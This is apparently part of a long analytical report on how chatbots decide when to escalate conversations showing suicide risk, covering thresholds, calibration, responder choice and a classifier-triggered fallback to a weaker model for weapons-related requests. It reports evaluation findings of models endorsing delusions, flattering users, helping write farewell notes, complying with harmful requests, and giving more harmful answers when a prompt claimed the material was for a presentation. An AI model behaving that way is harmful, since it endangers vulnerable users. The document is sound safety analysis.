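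Switching models on every flag from the detector that produced 149,775 false flags would avert 1,380 × 199 = 274,620 units of harm and cause 149,775, so it would be worth doing even though 99 per cent of the switches were needless. Calling the police on every flag would not be worth doing, because the evidence has to multiply the odds by 444 to raise the probability from 0.15 per cent to 40 per cent, and a flag from this detector multiplies them by about 6. A police call also depends on a different probability, that somebody is in immediate danger, which must be lower than the probability that they have shown signs of suicidal planning.

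A better responder lowers the threshold, because B is larger. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a heart drug that causes a serious side effect in 1 per cent of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, only patients with a heart attack risk above 10 per cent should take it. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

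The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot's threshold should depend on the model the user is already talking to. Areias and colleagues found that their added instructions improved replies from the open model Qwen3.5-27B more than twice as much as those from GPT-5-chat, so a lower threshold would make sense for Qwen's users. If the responder doesn't improve the reply, B is zero and the threshold becomes C ÷ C, or 100 per cent. No threshold makes escalation worthwhile in that case, and the company should work on improving the responder instead.

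Some people will object to measuring suicide and inconvenience on the same scale. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes assigning costs to failures such as a mistaken refund, but setting a limit on the probability of each of the most severe failures. The system must meet those limits before it minimises cost.

A fixed limit on missed cases still implies a judgement about how many needless escalations are worth accepting to catch one more real case. Suppose a company decides that its detector may miss at most 5 per cent of real cases, and has to lower the threshold to 0.1 per cent to achieve that. At that threshold, it accepts 999 needless escalations to reach one more person in danger. A fixed limit is still useful because it stops the company from quietly accepting more missed cases whenever escalation becomes expensive.

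### Checking before acting

The cost rule covers only acting and doing nothing, but a system can also get more information. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, divides the probability of disease into three zones. A doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is unlikely enough and treat without further testing when it is likely enough. Testing is worthwhile only in between, where the result could change the decision.

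In a chatbot, the test could be a human reviewer who reads the conversation before anyone calls the police. Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity, f the reviewer's false-alarm rate and T the cost of the review. Comparing the average benefit of reviewing with that of doing nothing, and then with that of calling at once, gives the two thresholds:

lower threshold = (f × C + T) ÷ (s × B + f × C)

upper threshold = ((1 − f) × C − T) ÷ ((1 − f) × C + (1 − s) × B).

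This example keeps B at 6,000 and C at 4,000, and assumes that the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of real emergencies, wrongly confirms 10 per cent of non-emergencies and costs 20 units per conversation. The lower threshold is then 420 ÷ 5,800, or about 7 per cent, and the upper threshold is 3,580 ÷ 4,200, or about 85 per cent. These two thresholds and the threshold for switching models form a tiered system.

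| Probability of real danger | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | None |
| 0.5% to 7% | Switch models |
| 7% to 85% | Switch models, and a reviewer decides whether to call the police |
| Above 85% | Switch models and call the police at once |

If waiting for the reviewer also reduces the harm averted from 6,000 units to 5,000, the upper threshold falls to 70 per cent, because more cases are too urgent to wait.

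The two formulas assume that the reviewer answers yes or no with fixed error rates. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that this assumption leads to too little testing when the test gives a graded result. A reviewer who rates danger from 1 to 5 could call the police only at a 5 if danger seemed unlikely before the review, but at 3 or above if it seemed likely. Adjusting the cutoff this way makes the review worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities.

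### Comparing detectors across thresholds

People disagree about B and C, so a developer often has to choose a detector before anyone has agreed on a threshold. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Vickers and Elkin, introduced a method for this. The analyst picks a threshold probability t, counts the true and false flags at that threshold, and calculates

net benefit = true flags ÷ n − (false flags ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t),

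where n is the number of people. The last factor is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 20 per cent it is a quarter, so four false flags cancel out one true flag. The analyst repeats this for a range of thresholds and plots the results as a curve, alongside the curves for flagging everybody and flagging nobody. The best option at any threshold is the one with the highest net benefit.

The table applies the method to the three filters in Verily's comparison, using the error rates from that test and OpenAI's base rate of 0.05 per cent of messages. Each figure is the net benefit per million messages, so a value of 455 means the filter is worth as much as one that finds 455 real cases with no false flags.

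| | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily (sensitivity 99.0%, specificity 99.2%) | 455 | 74 | −1,504 |
| OpenAI (sensitivity 41.9%, specificity 99.9%) | 204 | 157 | −40 |
| NVIDIA (sensitivity 75.9%, specificity 75.6%) | −846 | −12,456 | −60,590 |
| Flag every message | −4,523 | −52,105 | −249,375 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Verily's filter is clearly best when a response is justified even at a low probability of a real case. When the probability must be at least 5 per cent, OpenAI's filter does better, although it misses more than half of the real cases. At 20 per cent, neither is better than doing nothing. The comparison tested each filter at only one setting, and Verily's could probably do better at the higher thresholds if it were stricter. The test also used Verily's own messages, which may have favoured its filter.

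*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) applied decision curve analysis to real conversations from krisenchat, a German text service for young people in crisis. For advanced suicidal engagement, which includes considering a method, making preparations and attempting suicide, the classifier had a net benefit of 0.20 to 0.25 at thresholds between 15 and 30 per cent, equivalent to finding at least 20 real cases in every 100 conversations with no false flags.

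That result would not carry over to a general chatbot. The researchers repeated the rarer kinds of conversation in the test set until each of three classes made up a third of it. Net benefit cannot exceed the base rate, so a perfect classifier could have scored at most 0.33 there. Where 0.15 per cent of cases are real, the maximum is 0.0015. Thomas also based the range of thresholds partly on how common each class was in the sample. The cost rule gives no reason to do that, because rarity affects how many conversations reach the threshold but not how bad a missed case is compared with a false flag.

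### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers

Many organisations never estimate B and C. They set the threshold at the score that produces as many flags as their staff can handle.

A common statistical alternative is Youden's index, which selects the score where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. With 1,500 real cases in a million, a point of sensitivity is 15 real cases and a point of specificity is 9,985 false flags, so the index counts one missed case as being as bad as about 666 false flags. That weighting may be about right for a model switch, but the resulting flags would overwhelm a team of reviewers.

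Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, compared ways of choosing a threshold at a 708-bed hospital in South Korea. The hospital's software rates each ward patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. The researchers took 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days as the manageable range for staff and chose a cutoff score that put the alarm rate in the middle of that range. They compared this cutoff with those chosen using Youden's index and the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is high only when both are high.

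| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 84% | 19.2 |
| Staff workload | 29 | 59% | 95% | 6.4 |
| Highest F1 score | 60 | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

With every bed full, Youden's index would produce about 136 alarms a day and the workload method about 45. Using the workload method instead would mean missing a fifth of the deteriorations and losing about half an hour of warning. Several of the study's authors work for the company that makes the software. The study used past records, so it can't show whether staff would have responded better to 45 alarms than to 136.

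Ash, a mental-health chatbot in live use, has an AI judge read each sampled conversation four times. Clinicians review the conversations it flags unless Ash's own safety classifier has already caught them. In September 2025, when one positive reading out of four was enough, the judge flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations. Clinicians read 276 of these and found real risk in 45, or 16 per cent. By December, when the rule required three positive readings, the judge flagged 224 of 10,000. Clinicians read 68 of these and found real risk in 35, or 51 per cent.

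The stricter December rule seems to miss few failures. Of the September conversations, 318 had only one or two positive readings and would not have been reviewed under that rule. *Beyond Simulations* reports no case among them in which Ash failed to respond properly to somebody at risk, although with 318 conversations the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.94 per cent.

Setting the threshold by capacity makes sense if the number of reviewers is fixed, because they then read the conversations most likely to be real cases. But the threshold will move for reasons unrelated to users' safety. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the threshold has to rise, and some messages that would have reached a reviewer before no longer will. A company can check whether it has too few reviewers by examining the flags just above the threshold. If the share of real cases among them is well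 above C ÷ (B + C), there are probably more conversations worth reading just below it.

### NEWS at 5 and at 7

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is tiered in the same way, with thresholds at 5 and 7. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) measured what each threshold would produce in 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The study counted patients as real cases if they died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care. For single sets of observations, the death or transfer had to happen within 24 hours.

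| | NEWS of 5 or more | NEWS of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Observations flagged | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity, per observation | 51.5% | 31.5% |
| Positive predictive value, per observation | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Patients flagged at least once | 115,301 (31.8%) | 51,491 (14.2%) |
| Deteriorating patients flagged beforehand | 14,055 (84.2%) | 11,238 (67.3%) |
| Median warning | 31 hours | 8 hours |

Sensitivity is much higher per patient than per observation, just as it was higher per conversation than per turn in the Sword Health study.

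Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 flags 63,810 more patients and catches 2,817 more deteriorations, which is about 23 extra patients for each extra deterioration. A threshold of 7 flags fewer than 5 patients for each deterioration it catches. The positive predictive value at a threshold of 5 is 9.5 per cent, but that average includes all the patients who scored 7 or more. Among observations that scored 5 or 6, only about 5.4 per cent preceded a deterioration.

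The cost rule applies to these marginal cases, where a hospital that responds at 5 accepts about 17 needless responses for each useful one. That is reasonable for an extra set of observations but would be hard to justify for an emergency team, which is a good reason to have two thresholds. The threshold of 5 also gives staff far more time, a benefit these counts don't measure.

A better detector can achieve more than any change of threshold. Edelson and colleagues also tested eCART, a machine-learning score, with its threshold set to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5. eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but flagged 41,540 fewer patients. Some of the researchers were from AgileMD, which sells eCART. But NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, did better than another AI score, the widely available Epic Deterioration Index.

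### Calibration

The cost rule needs a probability, but many detectors produce only a score. A detector is well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the conversations it scores at 10 per cent turn out to be real cases, and likewise at every other level. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues give an example of a model that ranks people well but is badly calibrated. If a cancer model's predictions were all divided by ten, the order of the patients would stay the same, but a man with a 40 per cent risk would be told it was 4 per cent and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

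Detectors of rare dangers are especially prone to the opposite error, because developers usually train them on data with a far higher proportion of real cases than live traffic contains. Suppose that half of the training conversations are real cases, and the detector scores a new one at 90 per cent. That score raises the odds of a real case ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. If only 0.15 per cent of live conversations are real cases, the same ninefold increase gives a probability of just 1.3 per cent. A company that took the 90 per cent literally would send the police to people who were almost certainly safe.

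Correcting for the base rate is easy if each kind of conversation looks the same in training and in use. A sample of labelled live conversations can show whether this holds. Calibration can be poor for other reasons. Thomas found that the krisenchat classifier gave probabilities that were too high at the lower thresholds and too low above 50 per cent, and warned that its net benefit may therefore be overstated.

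### Drift

A threshold that is right today can become wrong without anybody changing it, because users find new ways of expressing distress, the base rate changes, and companies replace the models that do the detecting. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three AI judges assess the same 3,000 items for signs of crisis. All three agreed on 93 per cent of the items, but Claude flagged 16.2 per cent, Gemini 12.0 and GPT-5 10.7. Replacing Claude with GPT-5 would therefore cut the number of flags by about a third, and anyone looking only at the flag count would think users had become safer.

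To separate these causes, a company can run the old and new detectors on the same stored conversations, so that any difference in the results must come from the detectors. If the same detector flags more of this month's conversations than last month's, either the users or their language has changed, and only people reading a sample can tell which. Small changes may also be due to chance. Under the stricter rule of three positive readings, the Ash judge would have flagged 258 conversations in September and 224 in December, a difference that random sampling could easily produce.

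### Different groups of people

A single threshold can also work differently for different people. *The effect of fractional inspired oxygen concentration on early warning score performance* (Malycha, Farajidavar and colleagues, 2019) tested NEWS on patients who needed oxygen at a hospital in Portsmouth, England. *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Thorén, Joelsson-Alm and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 898 patients in Sweden whom a rapid response team had already seen. Both studies counted deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care within 24 hours, and the Swedish one also counted cardiac arrests.

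| Patients | Base rate | Flagged at 5 | Real, of those flagged at 5 | Flagged at 7 | Real, of those flagged at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ward patients, Yale | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Patients on oxygen, Portsmouth | 2.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Patients seen by a team, Sweden | 41% | 89.2% | 42.4% | 71.2% | 45.7% |

Patients on oxygen are more likely to deteriorate than the average ward patient at Yale, but a NEWS score of 5 or 6 meant a risk of about 3 per cent for them, compared with 5.4 per cent at Yale. NEWS adds two points for extra oxygen, so these patients start closer to the threshold. In Sweden, a threshold of 5 flagged nearly every patient the team was called to see, because a high score was often the reason for the call.

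If the costs are the same for two groups, the cost rule gives them the same probability threshold, but each group may reach that probability at a different score. A hospital could set a higher NEWS threshold for patients on oxygen, for example, but a score designed for the group can work better than a new threshold. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compared NEWS with a geriatric score in frail older patients, using a threshold of 5 for both. NEWS produced 879 alerts and caught 36 per cent of deteriorations, while the geriatric score produced 773 alerts and caught 40 per cent. Raising the threshold on an ordinary score can also greatly reduce its sensitivity in this age group. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, the sensitivity of NEWS fell from 72 to 42 per cent when the threshold was raised so that 10 per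 cent of flags were real instead of 5 per cent.

Nobody has published comparable figures for chatbots by age, language or diagnosis, and collecting them will be difficult because few conversations involve risk. Clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations found six people at risk. The judge had flagged all six, but with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 54 to 100 per cent. Finding six real cases in each of ten groups by random sampling would require about 6,000 conversations on Ash, where 1 per cent involve risk, or 40,000 on a service where 0.15 per cent do. Even then, the estimate for each group would be no more precise than the one from the 600 Ash conversations.

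## Choosing what takes over

A threshold determines which conversations leave the default model, but escalation only helps if the new responder handles them better. The cost rule used a single figure, B, for the harm that escalation averts in a real case. But B varies between conversations, because the default model handles some dangerous ones well and others badly. A company should escalate when it expects the responder's improvement over the default model to outweigh the drawbacks of switching, so the riskiest conversations are not always the ones to escalate.

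### Escalating by benefit

Suppose a proper reply averts 100 units of harm when the danger is real, and switching models causes 2 units. One user writes plainly that he intends to kill himself tonight. Another wants help with a resignation letter. She has slept three hours in two days, and she is resigning because she plans to put her savings into a business idea she had last night. The default model recognises the first message as an emergency but usually treats the second as a writing task.

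| | Plain statement of intent | Resignation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of real danger | 60% | 10% |
| Proper replies from the default model | 95% | 30% |
| Proper replies from the responder | 97% | 90% |
| Harm averted by switching | 0.60 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.2 | 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6 |
| Harm averted minus cost of switching | −0.8 | +4 |

A system that switched models whenever the risk passed 50 per cent would get both cases wrong. The man needs more help than the first model gives him, and a person might be able to provide it, but a second model would add almost nothing.

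These numbers are invented, but tests of real models show a similar pattern. In August 2026 Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes.

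Computer scientists call this kind of decision learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) consider a classifier that can either label a case itself or pass it to an expert, such as a doctor. If all mistakes are equally serious and the expert's time is free, the classifier should pass a case to the expert when the expert is more likely to label it correctly. Difficulty alone isn't a reason to defer, since the expert may find the case just as hard. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can specialize in the cases it will keep. A chatbot company should be wary of training its default model this way, because that model also has to answer every dangerous message that the detector misses.

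Companies often send special offers to the customers they think are most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) reports two field experiments in which these customers were not necessarily the ones an offer persuaded to stay. Choosing customers by their estimated response to the offer worked better than choosing them by risk.

Ascarza needed experiments because nobody can observe what one customer would have done both with and without an offer. A chatbot company can compare two models' replies without an experiment by having both models answer the same stored conversation and asking clinicians to grade the replies. It can then train the detector to predict the difference in grades. But it still can't see how the user would have fared after each reply.

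Small differences between models take a lot of grading to measure. Clinicians would have to grade about 1,500 replies from each model to reliably detect a gap between 95 and 97 per cent, whereas about a dozen from each would usually reveal a gap between 30 and 90 per cent. Switching models matters least when the gap is small, so this difficulty is less serious than it looks. The bigger problem is that the estimates go out of date whenever the company updates either model.

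### Whether a stronger model is safer

A "stronger" model may be newer or larger, or may reason more before it answers, and the evidence differs for each. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently, but OpenAI had trained them to reason about those guidelines, so the result may not hold for stronger models in general.

#### Newer models

Models have improved a lot over a couple of years. In Transluce's tests, the newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

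The trend is much less dependable from one release to the next. *Beyond Simulations* tested several models on prompts about suicide and self-harm and counted the harmful answers. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 12 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 29 per cent. Slingshot AI ran the comparison, and its own product, Ash, gave harmful answers 0.4 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent when the prompt added that the material was for a presentation, not far below GPT-5's 13 per cent. Slingshot tested the other companies' models through their programming interfaces, without whatever protections their apps add. Every model scored close to 100 per cent on two easier tests in the same study, so a company that used only those tests would have seen no difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

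OpenAI's own figures show a similar reversal. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's August model update, covers two new models, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna. In one test, simulated users hold long conversations designed to draw out bad replies, and a grader measures the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. HealthBench Professional measures how well a model handles clinicians' questions.

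| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm conversations, compliant replies | 83.9% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| HealthBench Professional score | 38.4 | not given | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Sol was far better at medicine than GPT-5.5 Instant, but 9.9 per cent of its replies about self-harm were non-compliant, against 3.3 per cent for the June update, a statistically significant difference. This regression may matter little in use, because OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried Sol on live traffic, and it ran the simulated conversations at the lowest reasoning setting and without the product's other safeguards. But someone choosing a responder by medical score would have picked Sol, despite its much worse result on self-harm in this test. The largest gain in the self-harm row, 12.8 points, came from updates to an existing model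 whose name did not change.

#### Larger models

Luna did about as well as Sol on self-harm despite being smaller. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent advantage for larger models. The study gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful requests and combined ten measures of their reasoning and answers into a safety score out of 100. DeepSeek's R1 models improved with size, from 34 for the smallest to 51 for the largest. Alibaba's Qwen3 models improved up to a point, but the largest, with 235 billion parameters, scored only 54, compared with 76 for one with 30 billion.

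The largest Qwen3 model often treated a malicious aim as a reasonable premise and worked out how to achieve it, which Gao and colleagues call an "always-help" tendency. A more capable model with this tendency gives more usable answers to requests it should have questioned.

#### More reasoning

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the model. Gao and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made the mid-sized models safer. They refused more often, and their answers were less risky and harder to act on. But reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest model riskier.

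This is compatible with OpenAI's experience. If developers have trained a model to apply its safety rules when it reasons, extra reasoning gives it more time to do so. Otherwise, the model can use that time to work out a more complete answer to a harmful request. But SafeRBench tests harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about how reasoning affects replies to people in distress.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. The researchers collected chat transcripts from 18 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and split them into 589 conversation histories. Each model received a history that ended with a user's message and wrote the next reply. Graders then checked the replies for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion, flattering the user or helping with something harmful. Some of this behaviour was less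 common in larger and more recent models, but the researchers found no steady improvement across all categories with size, recency or amount of reasoning. In some model families, the larger model did worse.

Their method also imitates a mid-conversation switch well, since each model takes over a conversation that another one started. Every model they tested showed less delusional and flattering behaviour than the original chatbot had. Switching may not explain the improvement, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, also did far better when given the same histories again. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to having selected conversations that went badly. The original deployments may also have had instructions or memories that the test lacked. A company that replays flagged conversations through a new model should therefore replay them through the old one too,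 so that it doesn't credit the switch with improvement the old model would have shown on a second attempt.

#### Choosing from these results

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of good and bad behaviour towards users. The rankings changed with the benchmark and the user's age, so a company choosing a responder for teenagers who mention self-harm should test candidates on that task. It should give particular attention to harm avoidance, because the best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 in how often they showed helpful behaviour.

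It should also test them on conversations flagged by mistake. With a low threshold, nearly everyone who reaches the responder is in no danger, so a model that handles emergencies excellently but is tiresome the rest of the time will annoy most of the people it talks to. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that could help. It was built with more than 80 licensed experts and covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update, includes this test alongside the simulated conversations.

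### Retraining the default model

A company that can make a better responder can often improve its default model instead. OpenAI did this between August and October 2025, when it retrained GPT-5 Instant with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after the retraining. Its scores are the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policies.

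| Test | 15 August | 3 October | Reduction in bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The first two gains look larger than they would in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, so the August model was bound to score low. The first test, labelled "mental health", also leaves out suicide and self-harm, which have separate tests and improved less. OpenAI estimates that, overall, replies falling short of the behaviour it wanted became 65 to 80 per cent less common.

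Retraining has a great advantage over switching because it doesn't depend on a detector. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the detector missed 120 of the 1,500 people at risk. Retraining improves the default model that answers those 120 people, who would never be switched to a better responder. It also avoids handovers and the risk that a false flag sends a user to the wrong model.

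On the other hand, retraining changes the model for everyone, whereas a company can make a separate responder as cautious as it likes without affecting unrelated requests. The October version of GPT-5 Instant's accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 46 to 44 per cent, though a difference this small may have nothing to do with the safety work. Retraining is also slow. Seven weeks passed between the two versions, but a company that finds a serious weakness in its default model can redirect flagged conversations as soon as it has a better model available.

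### Giving the same model a protocol

The cheapest alternative is to keep the model and change its instructions, as Sword Health's safety layer does. The developers based its protocol on clinical guidelines and established tools such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the Stanley-Brown Safety Plan. The scale is a series of questions that distinguishes a wish to be dead from a definite plan. In the safety plan, a person lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

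Without knowing whether the layer was on, psychologists sorted the replies into four groups: proper escalation, too little, too much or none. To count as proper escalation, a reply had to ask about the danger, offer suitable crisis resources, match the urgency of the situation and follow up. A sympathetic paragraph that ended with a hotline number would probably count as too little if the user had just mentioned having a plan.

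Areias and colleagues estimated the probability of proper escalation for each model. The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals.

| | Without the safety layer | With the safety layer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% (27.9 to 85.9) | 88.5% (68.6 to 96.7) | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% (14.0 to 45.0) | 87.5% (66.0 to 96.0) | 59.2 |

If the central estimates are right, a company that runs Qwen could gain 34.6 points by switching flagged users to GPT-5-chat, or 59.2 points by keeping them on Qwen and adding the protocol. Doing both would gain only one point more than the protocol alone. The large difference between the two models almost disappeared once both had instructions for the situation.

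The protocol worked without making the models alarmist. Excessive escalation rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 per cent with Qwen and did not change measurably with GPT-5-chat. Qwen's replies also preserved rapport somewhat better with the layer on, though the psychologists still rated them low on rapport.

The gain would probably be smaller in real use. The patients were simulated, Sword Health employs most of the researchers, and the intervals are wide, so the true gain for GPT-5-chat could be anywhere from 7 to 50 points. The protocol also tells the models to do much of what the grading scheme rewards, such as asking direct questions and giving crisis resources, so part of the gain may only reflect the models following instructions. The results don't show whether a person in danger would be more likely to accept help.

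Areias and colleagues also tested the models only with the whole layer or with none of it, not with the protocol permanently in the prompt. They argue that permanent instructions are not enough, citing an earlier study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate despite such instructions, mainly because the model underestimated the danger. But that study used a different set-up. If a permanent protocol worked as well as the whole layer, the detector would not improve these replies, although a company might still want it to keep safety questions out of ordinary conversations.

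Something similar may be true of consumer apps. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the companies' apps than through developer interfaces, apart from the apps' banners with crisis resources. The comparison covers everything the apps add, so it can't isolate the effect of routing. But if switching models produced much better replies than the default model now gives, the apps should have been safer.

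### What a handover loses

When one model replaces another, the new one has to process the conversation from the beginning, while the original model can reuse cached results from earlier messages. Cached text can cost a tenth as much to process as new text, according to *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For a 20,000-token conversation, staying with the same model might cost as much as processing 2,000 new tokens, while switching to a model with the same prices would cost the full 20,000. The expense is trivial if it helps someone in danger, but false flags incur it too. The extra processing can also delay the reply.

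The alternative is to give the responder a summary. This is cheaper and faster, but the responder inherits the summary's mistakes, and OpenAI's safety summaries scored noticeably lower for factual accuracy than for relevance. A summary can also be too vague, since "user mentioned pills" could describe a suicide plan or a prescription.

A responder that receives the full conversation may start to behave like the model it replaces. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of a troubled conversation, it showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less. The previous chatbot's replies caused only part of this effect, so deleting them would not fully remove it. A company could test whether added instructions help, such as telling the responder that the earlier replies may have been wrong.

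Designers also have to decide how long the responder stays. Deciding separately for each message, as ChatGPT's router did in 2025, limits the harm of a false flag to one reply, but the detector then has to recognise the danger again every time. Sword Health's system caught 57 per cent of the individual turns that contained risk. If a detector like that missed turns at random, and a user wrote five risky messages, routing each message separately would send an average of about 2.9 of them to the responder. If the responder stayed after the first flag, it would receive about 4.3. The user would also not have to explain a crisis to two models taking turns.

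When a user is in distress, the responder should usually stay for at least several messages after the last sign of danger. The case for this is weaker if the responder is irritating to talk to about other things, because a false flag would then spoil the rest of the conversation. A protocol largely avoids this problem because it keeps the same model and voice. The company can leave the extra instructions in place without the user noticing much.

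### Human responders

A person can do things that no reply can, such as sit with somebody until the morning. The people a chatbot company might call on differ in what they can do and how soon.

| Responder | What they can do | What determines the speed | When they are a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reviewer | Read the conversation, dismiss a false flag, decide whom to contact | Length of the queue and hours of work | When nobody is on duty |
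| Parent | Go to the child, remove dangerous objects, arrange care | Whether the alert arrives and the parent sees it | When the parent is the cause of the danger |
| Trusted contact, whom the user has named in advance | Telephone or visit, with the user's prior agreement | Whether they are awake, and how near they are | When the friendship has ended or the contact is also in crisis |
| Crisis counsellor | Assess the danger and talk the person through it | How soon the user calls or writes | When the user refuses to make contact |
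| Police or ambulance | Enter a home, take someone to hospital | Whether the company knows where the user is | When danger is not immediate, or the visit could itself cause harm |

A company reviewer is often the first person to respond, because the other four responders can't easily judge whether a flag is correct. Reviewers who audit stored conversations, as Ash's clinicians do, can improve the system for future users, but they usually read a conversation too late to help the person who wrote it.

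Parents and trusted contacts know the user, so they may see at once that a message was a joke or out of character. They can also be there in person. OpenAI's September 2025 plan for ChatGPT included notifying parents when it detected that their teenager was in acute distress, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that a notification did not arrive. If a teenager has written about violence at home, alerting the parents could do more harm than failing to reach them. Someone therefore has to read the conversation for signs of such violence before the alert goes out, even though this delays it.

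A crisis line is the easiest responder to add, because the chatbot can give the number in its first reply. In the United States, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline takes calls at any hour. A crisis line is also the easiest responder to overrate, because the user still has to call. Counting the conversations in which a chatbot gave the number doesn't measure how many people used it.

Speed matters as much as skill in comparing these responders. Suppose that a better model reply reaches everyone whom the detector flags and averts harm in 5 per cent of real cases. A person reaches only a quarter of real cases in time and averts harm in 30 per cent of those, or 7.5 per cent overall. If the model replies at once and the person follows up, the combined figure is 5 + 0.95 × 7.5, or about 12 per cent. Doubling the effect of the model's reply would raise this to about 17 per cent, while doubling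 the share of people reached in time would raise it to about 19. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why a company shouldn't make the user wait for a human when the model can keep the conversation going in the meantime.

### Fallback to a weaker model

With cyberattacks and biological weapons, the switch goes in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how this works for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two highly capable models that Anthropic released in 2026. Classifiers check every request for offensive hacking techniques, biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. They also check everything Fable reads, so a file or web page can trigger a switch even when the user types nothing suspicious.

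When a classifier blocks a request, Claude runs it again on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to another model. Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Anthropic credits users for the cost of having the second model process the conversation from the start.

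When someone is building a weapon, the system switches to a less capable model instead of a more capable one, because a good reply would make that person more dangerous. The principle of escalating by benefit still applies, but the benefit here is that the substitute gives an attacker less help.

The company could simply refuse, but most people who ask about viruses or software exploits have legitimate reasons. Suppose that an honest user gains 10 units from Fable's answer, 8 from an Opus answer and nothing from a refusal. A malicious user does 1,000 units of harm with Fable's help, 100 with Opus's and none after a refusal. If the probability that the user is malicious is p, the expected values are

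Fable: 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

Opus: 8 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

refusal: 0.

Fable is the best choice when p is below 0.22 per cent, Opus is best between 0.22 and 7.4 per cent, and refusing is best above that. At a p of 1 per cent, Fable's answer would do slightly more harm than good on average (−0.1), while the Opus answer is worth 6.9. Fallback is useful in this middle range, where the risk is too high for the strongest model but too low to justify refusing everyone. Anthropic's arrangement also handles the highest range, because Opus has its own safeguards and can block the request.

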